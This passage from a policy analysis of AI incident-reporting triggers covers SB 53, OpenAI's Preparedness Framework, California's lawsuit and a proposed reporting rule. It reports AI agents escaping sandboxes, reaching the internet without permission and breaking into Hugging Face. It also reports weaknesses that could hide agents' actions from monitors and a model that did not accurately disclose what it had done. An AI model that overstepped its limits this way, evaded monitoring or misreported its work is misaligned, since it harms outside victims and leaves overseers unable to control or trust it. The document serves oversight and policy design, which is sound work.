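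The absence of an event is only mildly reassuring. Suppose again that the event occurs in 50 percent of dangerous models and 5 percent of harmless ones. If working monitoring detects no event, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent. If nobody was monitoring the model, the probability stays at 1 percent.

### What refineries and airlines learned

Other industries have long distinguished between lagging indicators, which count harm that has happened, and leading indicators, which measure how well protections are working. Oil and chemical companies learned the difference from disasters such as the March 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180. A panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had relied too much on injury rates to judge the safety of its refineries. Those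 rates mostly reflect accidents such as falls and cuts, and they can improve while the risk of an explosion grows.

The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, called for better indicators. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published Recommended Practice 754, a standard with four tiers of indicators. Tier 1 covers the most serious leaks and other releases of material, and Tier 2 covers smaller ones. Tier 3 counts challenges to safety systems, such as a process going outside its safe limits. Tier 4 covers everyday discipline, such as whether staff have finished overdue repairs and training.

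AI incidents would fit into similar tiers. The break-in at Hugging Face belongs near the top, because OpenAI failed to contain its agents and they harmed an outside company. The unauthorized internet access in May resembles a Tier 3 event, since a barrier failed before anyone outside was harmed. Tier 4 measures would include the share of agents' work that a company monitors and how quickly its staff respond to alerts.

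The oil industry's standard treats only the first two tiers as suitable for public comparisons between companies. Sites use the lower tiers mainly to manage themselves, because those counts depend heavily on each site's equipment and procedures. Counts from AI developers would be hard to compare for the same reason, since developers with more barriers would tend to record more barrier failures.

A warning may not prevent an accident if it stays within one company. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

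In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to share such near misses. Crews and controllers report to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system gathers many warnings that nobody would otherwise hear about. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not show how often a problem occurs.

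AI developers could learn from each other's near misses in the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic's early Mythos model escaped and went further than the tester had asked. The escape gave every developer a reason to check its sandboxes three months before the July attack, although it did not show that OpenAI's agents would attack anyone.

#### Small incidents and rare disasters

Having few small incidents does not necessarily mean that a company is unlikely to have a disaster. The belief that it does owes much to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator. In 1931 he estimated that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers took this to mean that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion.

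Later evidence undermines this use of the ratio. In *Accidents and Fatal Accidents* (1998), Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal and nonfatal accident rates in Finnish construction tended to move in opposite directions. Changes in how often people reported minor accidents might explain part of this, but a measure that can improve as deaths rise is a poor guide to deaths. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, managers were aboard to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

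Small incidents are more useful as warnings when they share a cause with the disaster. A failed pressure valve is much better evidence about the pressure in an oil well than a worker tripping on a staircase. The May events at OpenAI were informative because agents stuck on impossible tasks were already looking for a way through Artifactory, as they did again in July. A count of all model misbehavior would mix those events with cases such as the model that uploaded a file about lakes. That count could fall after a developer fixed a common, minor fault, even if more of its agents were getting out of their sandboxes.

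## Who decides that a trigger has been met, and how is the decision contested?

For most triggers in force, the developer decides. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and recommends whether to treat a threshold as crossed. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework, but OpenAI investigates these reports itself.

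An agency, an outside auditor or a court could decide instead. Each sees different evidence and has different reasons to want a trigger to be found met or not met.

| Decider | Evidence it can see | What a finding means for it | Who can challenge the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | All its own transcripts, test results and unreleased models | Cost, delay and bad publicity, though less blame if something goes wrong later | Its employees; the attorney general, where the law binds the company to its own rule |
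| Agency | Public facts, companies' reports and whatever it can get by subpoena | More work and perhaps a lawsuit, but also credit for acting | The developer, in court; legislators, at hearings |
| Outside auditor | What the developer agrees to show, or what a law makes it show | Possibly the loss of future fees or access | The developer; other researchers, if they can see the data |
| Court | What the two sides can obtain and put in evidence | Little, since judges have no stake in the outcome | The losing side, on appeal |

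The developer knows the most about whether a trigger has been met, but it usually also has the most to lose if one has. A court is the most independent but learns the facts last. California, for example, sued OpenAI 128 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began. Agencies often start with very little information. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion. They argued from "facts already in the public record" that OpenAI might have broken the law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Most of those facts came from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

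### The safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with a precautionary High rating in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework, claiming that it had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that go with that rating. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied.

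OpenAI argued in its defense that a model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It had already made this argument in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), where it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and promised to clarify its intended meaning in later versions.

The argument depends on one row of a table in the framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. The words "in conjunction with" are in the neighboring column, which describes the risk that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might get past sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI treated that description as limiting when the safeguards are required.

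The critics' reading fits the text better. A drafter who wanted a condition to limit a duty would normally put it next to the duty. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary published before the dispute, also treats cybersecurity as the only category that triggers such safeguards.

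OpenAI's reading has some support, though. If the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, safeguards for a model with just one cost money and achieve little. The framework also lists a misalignment report as a possible response when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any category. That entry would be partly redundant if a High rating in cybersecurity were enough by itself. The critics could answer that the entry is still needed for other categories, such as biology.

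Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on proxy tests and its experts' judgment, and admitted that it had no robust test. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not show the ability was missing, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card also gives the critics some support, reporting that US government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. That falls short of carrying out a major cyberattack unaided, which is roughly how OpenAI defines the ability, but it makes it hard to defend a confident claim that the model lacks long-range autonomy.

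OpenAI therefore handled doubt in opposite ways in the same document. It treated the model as having a High level of hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy, which it could not reliably rule out either. This may be because the two findings had very different consequences. OpenAI had spent months preparing its safeguards against misuse by customers, but it said its monitoring of internal use checked the model's work only afterwards and would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment.

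The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling seems to have followed. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model is released.

### Whether the July models were Critical

A similar argument followed the intrusion, with more at stake because a Critical rating requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On July 25, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several specialists thought the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

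Under OpenAI's framework, a model meets the threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find, without human help, unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the models met the Critical threshold on a plain reading of its criteria. The models had worked independently over a weekend, tried different ways into Hugging Face and chained together several previously unknown flaws. Calvin thought the unreleased model seemed to meet the criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this was not Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked.

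Johnston also saw that OpenAI might argue that "all severity levels" requires flaws that give an attacker deep control of an operating system, and it was unclear whether any of the July flaws were that serious. The word "many" is another obstacle to meeting the threshold through exploits, since a single intrusion involves few targets.

The strategy route fits the July attack better. Nobody had given the agents even a general goal of attacking a company. But OpenAI could dispute whether Hugging Face was a hardened target, or whether the strategy was new, since the agents relied partly on stolen credentials. The framework is also written in terms of what "a model" can do, while about 700 agents took part in the attack. It seems reasonable to count what copies of a model achieve together, because a developer able to run one copy can usually run hundreds, but the text is unclear on this.

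OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the rating and promised a technical report after its review. It came closest to answering on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it wrote that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical, and that its upcoming Astra model had played no part in the intrusion. It did not name the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold* reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to be rated Critical, so the research model presumably never received that rating.

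OpenAI had in any case stopped all training and use of the research model on July 25, which was much the same as what a Critical rating would have immediately required. But OpenAI could end its voluntary pause whenever it liked, whereas a Critical rating would have committed it to specifying safeguards before resuming, and outsiders could have asked to see them.

The intrusion also revived the argument from February. The attacking models had worked on their own for days, and Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were. On July 20, OpenAI had described an internal model designed to work autonomously for very long periods. It had paused access to that model after seeing unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. By then, OpenAI could hardly have argued that its models still lacked long-range autonomy.

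### California's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta did not need to settle any of these questions before suing OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco Superior Court, relies on two general laws:

- The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about the safeguards and oversight in its testing.
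- Public nuisance law covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's testing put anyone with an internet-connected computer at risk.

Neither claim requires a critical safety incident. To apply SB 53's reporting rule, officials would have to decide whether a model deceived OpenAI. The Unfair Competition Law lets a court consider whether the company deceived the public, and courts have far more practice judging what companies tell their customers. California's emergency office said in August that the intrusion was not reportable, but it was applying a different test, so the lawsuit doesn't contradict its view.

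General laws also have a weakness here because they contain no technical standard. The court may have to decide which safeguards a careful developer would have used in July. It may rely on OpenAI's promises, since Bonta alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies. A developer that promised less would be harder to accuse of misleading anyone.

#### The 80 incidents

According to California's complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), makes a stronger claim, describing the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are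 not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

How alarming the 80 cases are depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from the Preparedness Framework, includes "evading the controls of a model developer or user" in its definition. If OpenAI used that definition, the cases could range from a break-in at another company to an agent briefly getting around a file restriction.

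Bonta says he cannot tell, because OpenAI has refused to provide details. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. When he served a subpoena at the end of September, OpenAI had said it would provide information about the July incident. A subpoena gives an agency a right to evidence, but the agency may still need a judge to enforce it.

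#### Remedies, reply and status

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair competition and give up the resulting profits. IBTimes UK reports that the state seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

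The penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted one violation for each of a hypothetical million misled customers, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Unless the court counts by customer or in some similar way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter much more than the fine.

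OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that the state seems to be singling out OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behavior. The reply doesn't address whether OpenAI misled people about its testing. It might help OpenAI against the nuisance claim if the company can show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it could also hurt, because a problem that every laboratory knows about is easier to foresee.

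As of November 17, the case was still at the stage of allegations, and no court had ruled on either claim.

### The reward for not finding anything

When a finding triggers a burdensome duty, the person responsible for the finding has a reason to avoid making it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but it was one of his reasons for supporting the revision that loosened the company's commitments.

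A simple comparison shows how strong the pressure can be. Let c be what the duty would cost a developer, f the fine for wrongly denying that the trigger was met, and d the chance of being caught. If money were all that mattered, the developer would save by staying silent whenever:

c > d × f

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If staying silent counted as one violation and the triggered duty cost more than $1 million, a developer would save money by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught. Pausing development of a leading model would almost certainly cost more than that. Developers' concern about their reputations and about lawsuits like California's weakens the incentive to stay silent, but the fine adds very little deterrence.

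A developer can avoid a finding without lying by choosing not to look, which also lowers d because it leaves less evidence for anyone to discover later. It can also read its rule narrowly, even when the rule sets a numerical limit. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI set its 50 percent limit on dishonesty in the MASK benchmark, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent and argued that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. The company and its critics disagreed about which models the rule covered, not about the score.

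Google's framework calls for new tests when an update brings a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose tests still applied, and later said that it had done additional tests. That may be true, but the public could not see the results to check.

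Other deciders have their own incentives. Auditors who depend on a developer for access may soften their findings, and METR and Redwood acknowledged that their wish to be invited back affected some of their drafting. An agency with few technical staff may prefer to read the law in a way that avoids a difficult investigation. An elected attorney general may gain from announcing many incidents before anyone has examined them.

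### Making the finding more independent

Illinois's law will require outside audits from 2028. An audit makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own rule, but the auditor can only check compliance with the rule as written. Gallagher's example is Anthropic, which published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its detailed commitments in a policy that the law does not enforce. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the thinner framework.

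Gallagher would have someone other than the companies write the rules, as in accounting. In the United States, a nonprofit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards that auditors apply. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed something similar for AI, in which the government sets the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies compete to develop the methods. The policy analyst Dean Ball, by contrast, considers SB 53's lack of prescription a strength, because the technology changes too fast for officials to define the best standard. His objection applies most to detailed technical rules, and much less to a rule that a company may not choose its own auditor or reinterpret its threshold on the day of a release.

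Audits also happen after the fact, and a yearly audit could miss several generations of models. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could shorten the delay. Evaluators who are on site when an alert arrives can ask about it that day, instead of negotiating for transcripts weeks later. They would need rights that the company cannot withdraw, including the right to publish. When METR studied the pace of Anthropic's progress from inside the company, Anthropic still decided which evidence the public could see.

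Minimum testing requirements address the problem of companies choosing not to test. OpenAI's framework promises outside testing only if the company decides a release warrants it and testers are available. A coalition of 25 attorneys general, including Bonta, wrote to Congress in September 2026 asking for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, with consistent benchmarks and experts chosen by regulators. After an incident, they wanted government investigators to publish their findings and to have direct access to companies' records, which would have avoided much of Bonta's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas.

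The state would also need people who can interpret what it received. Ziosi and her co-authors say SB 53 relies on developers to manage their risks and gives government bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. They think California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, a company's lawyers and engineers could probably outargue the state on a technical question such as whether a model has long-range autonomy.

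Employees are a cheaper source of evidence than auditors, and they often know about a problem earlier. At OpenAI they can, within limits, ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. An employee could therefore have noticed in February that the company was treating doubt about two abilities differently. That person might still not have told the state. California's legal protection for employees who report serious dangers does little about some reasons for silence, such as loyalty to colleagues or the fear that nobody else in the industry will hire them.

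### Prediction, classification and causation

Capability thresholds can lead to disputes because they require predicting what a model could do. In February, OpenAI and its critics had the same test scores for GPT-5.3-Codex but disagreed about what the model could do if it ran unsupervised for days. Such disputes are hard to settle in advance, and the developer has the most information but would also bear the duty. Outside evaluators with access to the model can judge better than a court because they can run more tests.

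Triggers based on observed events can lead to disputes over how to classify an event. By late August nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but people disagreed about whether this was deception and whether it had happened during the kind of evaluation the law exempts. More testing wouldn't settle these questions, but an agency could publish its interpretation before the next incident, so that a developer could not claim the wording was ambiguous when that suited it. The argument about the Critical level was also partly about classification, since the specialists were arguing over how words such as "many" and "hardened" applied to an event that had already happened.

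When the trigger is realized harm, the dispute shifts to causation. Bonta calls the July attack the "predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI describes a problem common to every major laboratory. If OpenAI is right, the same attack might have happened at a more careful company, and OpenAI's culture explains little. A court can investigate this better than the other deciders because it can make both sides hand over documents and question witnesses under oath. It could examine, for example, how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned this from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's published timeline begins with an alert from its own monitoring.

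## Which duties suit which trigger?

More burdensome duties should require stronger evidence. Someone can write a short report in an afternoon, so a weak signal is enough to justify requiring one. Pausing work on a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and most of that money would be wasted if every weak signal triggered a pause. Arnold and Llerena apply the same idea to disclosure by proposing that a wide range of events trigger the light reports state laws now require, and that the narrow categories in those laws be kept for more onerous disclosures.

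As with precautionary findings, whether a duty is worth imposing depends on its cost, the probability of danger and the loss it would prevent. To use invented figures, a $20,000 report that would help officials prevent a $20 million loss is worthwhile if the chance of that loss is one in 1,000. A $500 million pause needs a probability above 50 percent if it would prevent a $1 billion loss, but only 0.5 percent if it would prevent a $100 billion loss. The principle that costlier duties need stronger evidence therefore works for comparing duties that address the same danger. Not every pause should require strong proof, because the worst dangers can justify one on weak evidence.

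A short stop can also show whether a long one is justified. Suppose the chance of danger is 10 percent and the $500 million pause would prevent an expected loss of only $100 million. If a one-week stop costing $20 million would reveal whether the danger was real, the developer would need the full pause in only one case out of ten. The average cost would be $20 million plus a tenth of $500 million, or $70 million, which is less than the expected loss. This depends on the investigation giving a clear answer within the week. If it doesn't, someone has to decide whether to extend the stop while the developer loses money every day.

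### Three times OpenAI held back work

In August and September 2026, OpenAI held back work on three different grounds.

| | Astra, August 7 | Network breach, September 20 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Ability | Observed event | Behavior in tests |
| Evidence | Tests and experts' assessments could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity | Records of an agent reaching a public chatbot from an environment without live internet access | More deception than the previous model, and more acting beyond its authority |
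| Speed | Announced the day after the finding | Affected run stopped about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert; wider pause announced about five days after the breach | Announced shortly before the planned October release |
| Scope | Astra work that did not yet meet stricter controls | All training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Public release of one model |
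| What ended it | Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient; the largest training run restarted on August 28 | Repairs, after teams of agents had tried to break out; work resumed on October 1 | Nothing: OpenAI dropped the release |

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of August 6, after a few days of tests. It voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The evidence was preliminary, but the restriction was also limited, because work that already met the stricter controls could continue. OpenAI then moved the paused work to more secure environments, prioritizing safety research.

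By September 1, OpenAI had much stronger evidence of danger. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks from them. The company was loosening its restrictions anyway, because the hold depended on whether the safeguards were ready, and more evidence of Astra's ability did not extend it.

Part of the case for those safeguards was a test in which a model facing very hard hacking tasks could attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, published later that month, Astra attacked targets outside its task far more often than Sol did. The tasks differed, and the versions of Astra may have too, so both results could be correct. But whoever picks the test has a lot of influence over when a pause ends.

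The September pause rested on firmer evidence, because OpenAI had a record of what the agent did. The agent got stuck on a search task and questioned a public chatbot, which caused no known harm. But OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model "could not access the live internet", as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company. This one event disproved that assumption, and other training runs presumably relied on it too, which justified a much wider pause than the damage alone would have.

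Stopping the affected run took longer than it should have. Monitoring raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. The company later found that other agents had reached outside services by similar routes, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of those cases.

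OpenAI ended the pause after repairing flaws that had let agents testing its defenses escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, according to its account in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11 days are counted from the breach. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company announced the wider pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, and that it expects to "hit pause" again.

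METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore has only OpenAI's word that those weaknesses are fixed.

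The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra came from a comparison between models. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the new model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. In Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the difficulty of keeping an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

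Holding back a release is a suitable response to poor test results, because test behavior is an uncertain guide to behavior in real work and delaying one product usually costs less than halting research. OpenAI plans to keep training the underlying model for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But the main model in the July intrusion was never meant for release, so developers should also limit what a model may do inside the company when it tests poorly.

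A finding about a model's capabilities need not lead to a pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI's August 7 restrictions on Astra were similar in practice, pausing only work that lacked the required safeguards.

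### What the reform proposals would change

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the legal research group LawAI, want reporting to depend on whether information would change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. They suggest three kinds of information that would qualify:

- something unexpected
- a sign of advanced ability in a high-risk field such as biology or hacking
- evidence that safety or security measures failed

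This would mainly widen the observed-event trigger. Either deception or loss of control would be enough for a report, but neither would be necessary, and nobody would have to show a link to catastrophe. Signs of advanced ability would also be reportable before a model had misused that ability. The July intrusion fits all three descriptions, and the September breach fits at least the third.

Whether an event was "unexpected" is the weakest of these tests. A developer that had already seen several escapes could say it expected another, so the companies with the worst records might have the least to report. Evidence of a failed control is easier to check, since anyone with the logs can see that an agent got past it. Arnold and Llerena want an agency to refine the categories by regulation, partly because some kinds of event will become less informative as people understand them better.

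OpenAI's August 2026 proposal would have SB 53 require monitoring during training and testing for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It would also require stronger protection against models circumventing internal controls. Because the monitoring requirement covers conduct that "could" bypass controls, developers would have to look for dangerous conduct before anyone suffered a loss. But the quoted wording does not widen the list of reportable incidents, so a developer might have to watch for a break-in like July's and still not have to report it.

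Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, objects that such requirements would shield OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford them, though he accepts that the protections may be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Limiting the monitoring duty to large developers would answer much of his objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a very capable model.

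The Carnegie Endowment's report is a guide to putting laws like SB 53 into practice, including which companies to cover and how to handle information about incidents. Ziosi and her co-authors want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They say the method for triaging reports, or sorting them by urgency, is one of the early choices that will shape the system for years. Good triage would make a wide trigger more practical because officials would not have to give every report the same attention.

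On September 4, the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, with outside verification, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a framework could reduce what a company loses by pausing, since much of that loss comes from competitors who keep working. If they slow down too, weaker evidence can justify the pause.

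#### What has changed since July

As of the start of December 2026, California does not seem to have amended SB 53's incident trigger. A spokesperson for Governor Newsom told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Newsom's advisory panel did not propose faster reports and emergency shutdowns until November.

New York has set up ways to enforce its law without widening the trigger. The state's financial regulator, which houses the new AI office, has issued guidance requiring quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments, and the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The public will be able to report suspected incidents. The office will also publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives and recommend changes to the law, according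 to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. This gives the state a regular chance to reconsider its trigger.

A new bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would add annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI carries out, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. The research reports could give officials evidence about the automation of AI research before any company declared that a threshold had been met. Fines would reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A company that hid an incident for 30 days could owe $30 million for a first violation, which is less than a long pause might cost.

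### Too many reports, and other objections

A wide trigger could produce more reports than a small agency can read. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, and failures that never affected an outsider are presumably more common. If 10 developers each reported 500 such failures a quarter, and each report took an hour to read, the agency would need about 10 people reading full time. If each developer instead combined its cases into one quarterly report, the agency would have only 10 reports to read. Serious events would still need individual notices, because an unusual case can be missed in a total.

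California's emergency office also says that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. It is right about ordinary incidents, because officials would learn nothing about autonomy risk from a report that a criminal stole an employee's password. A rule that covers only what a model did without permission would exclude those cases and still cover the July intrusion.

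Reporting could also take time that a company needs to contain an emergency. Arnold and Llerena would let the company send a brief first notice if a fuller one would interfere, then give details once the event is over or when officials ask. They think slower reporting may be acceptable for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach. That seems too lenient for an attack by an unidentified agent, since OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own cloud systems six days after the break-in at Hugging Face ended.

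Developers worry about their secrets as well. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and cybersecurity before sharing the reports, according to the text on CounselStack. Officials may share too little. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what agencies can share from assessments of internal use, even though the federal government may need that information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

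A reporting duty can discourage testing if only the companies that test have anything to report. If companies can combine and anonymize their findings, discovering a problem does less damage to the company that finds it. Minimum testing requirements stop a company from escaping the duty by not testing. Regular deadlines for assessments remove the incentive to rush one just before a release, an argument that Arnold and Llerena credit to METR and similar organizations.

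### One combined design

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including how far a risk has materialized, who sends and receives reports, and what happens afterward. The rule below combines a trigger with several of those choices. It takes its 72-hour deadline from New York, its 60-day deadline from the EU Code and its 30-minute check from OpenAI's monitoring. The reporting deadlines start when the developer has reason to believe the event occurred.

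| Trigger | Proof needed | Duty | Deadline | Who confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent tries to get past a control, or does so without serious consequences | A log entry or transcript | Count it in a combined report, with the share of work monitored | Every quarter | Developer; an auditor samples the logs |
| An agent reaches the internet or gains administrator control without permission | An alert that staff cannot show to be false within 30 minutes | Stop that run and any other that could use the same route; notify the state briefly | Stop at once; notice within 72 hours | Staff on call; an outside evaluator before work restarts |
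| An agent enters another organization's systems without permission | Access logs; no need to show deception or loss | Tell the victim and the state, keep all records, report in full | Victim within 24 hours, state within 72 hours, full report within 60 days | State agency, with access to the records |
| A victim reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent | The victim's logs | Every large developer searches its own records for a match | 48 hours | State agency, which passes on the details |
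| Tests cannot rule out a critical ability | Results from the developer or an outside evaluator | Apply stricter controls and pause any work that cannot meet them | Before further use of the model | Outside evaluator, within 30 days |
| A model breaks rules in tests more often than a published limit | Repeated runs of a test chosen in advance | Hold the release and restrict internal use | Before release or wider internal use | Outside evaluator, who repeats the test |
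| A danger remains unresolved after a 30-day stop | Evidence of both its probability and the possible loss | Longer pause | Decision before the 30 days end | Court |
| Death, injury or serious damage | Records of the harm and a reasonable suspicion that a model contributed | Report and independent investigation; payment if a court finds liability | 24 hours for the first report | State investigators; court for payment |

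The deadline for telling victims addresses delays like the one over the Australian Medicare portal. According to Mediafax, OpenAI identified that event on August 11 but told the Australian government 30 days later. The court's role is similar to the one in Anthropic's draft federal bill. A judge would consider both the size and the probability of the possible loss, so an extreme danger could justify a long pause before anyone had proved it likely.

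#### The Hugging Face intrusion under this design

The agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8 would have been one entry in a quarterly count, which officials would not have seen until after June. The rule on unauthorized internet access would have mattered more, because an internal team noticed around May 26 that agents had reached the internet. OpenAI would then have had to stop the affected work and notify the state by about May 29. Repairing and testing the defenses took at most 11 days in September, so the same work starting on May 26 would have ended in early June, five weeks before the break-in. It might not have uncovered the flaws the agents used in July, but agents testing the defenses in September did find previously unknown flaws of that general kind.

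This design would have created two more chances to intervene. On June 27, the staff on call correctly traced an alert to the hacking test and let the test continue. A correct alert would have required them to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents controlled Artifactory, the service that supplied software packages, and hacking tests resumed two days later. Before the tests could resume, an outside evaluator would have had to confirm that the repairs worked, and might have found the remaining route that agents used on July 8.

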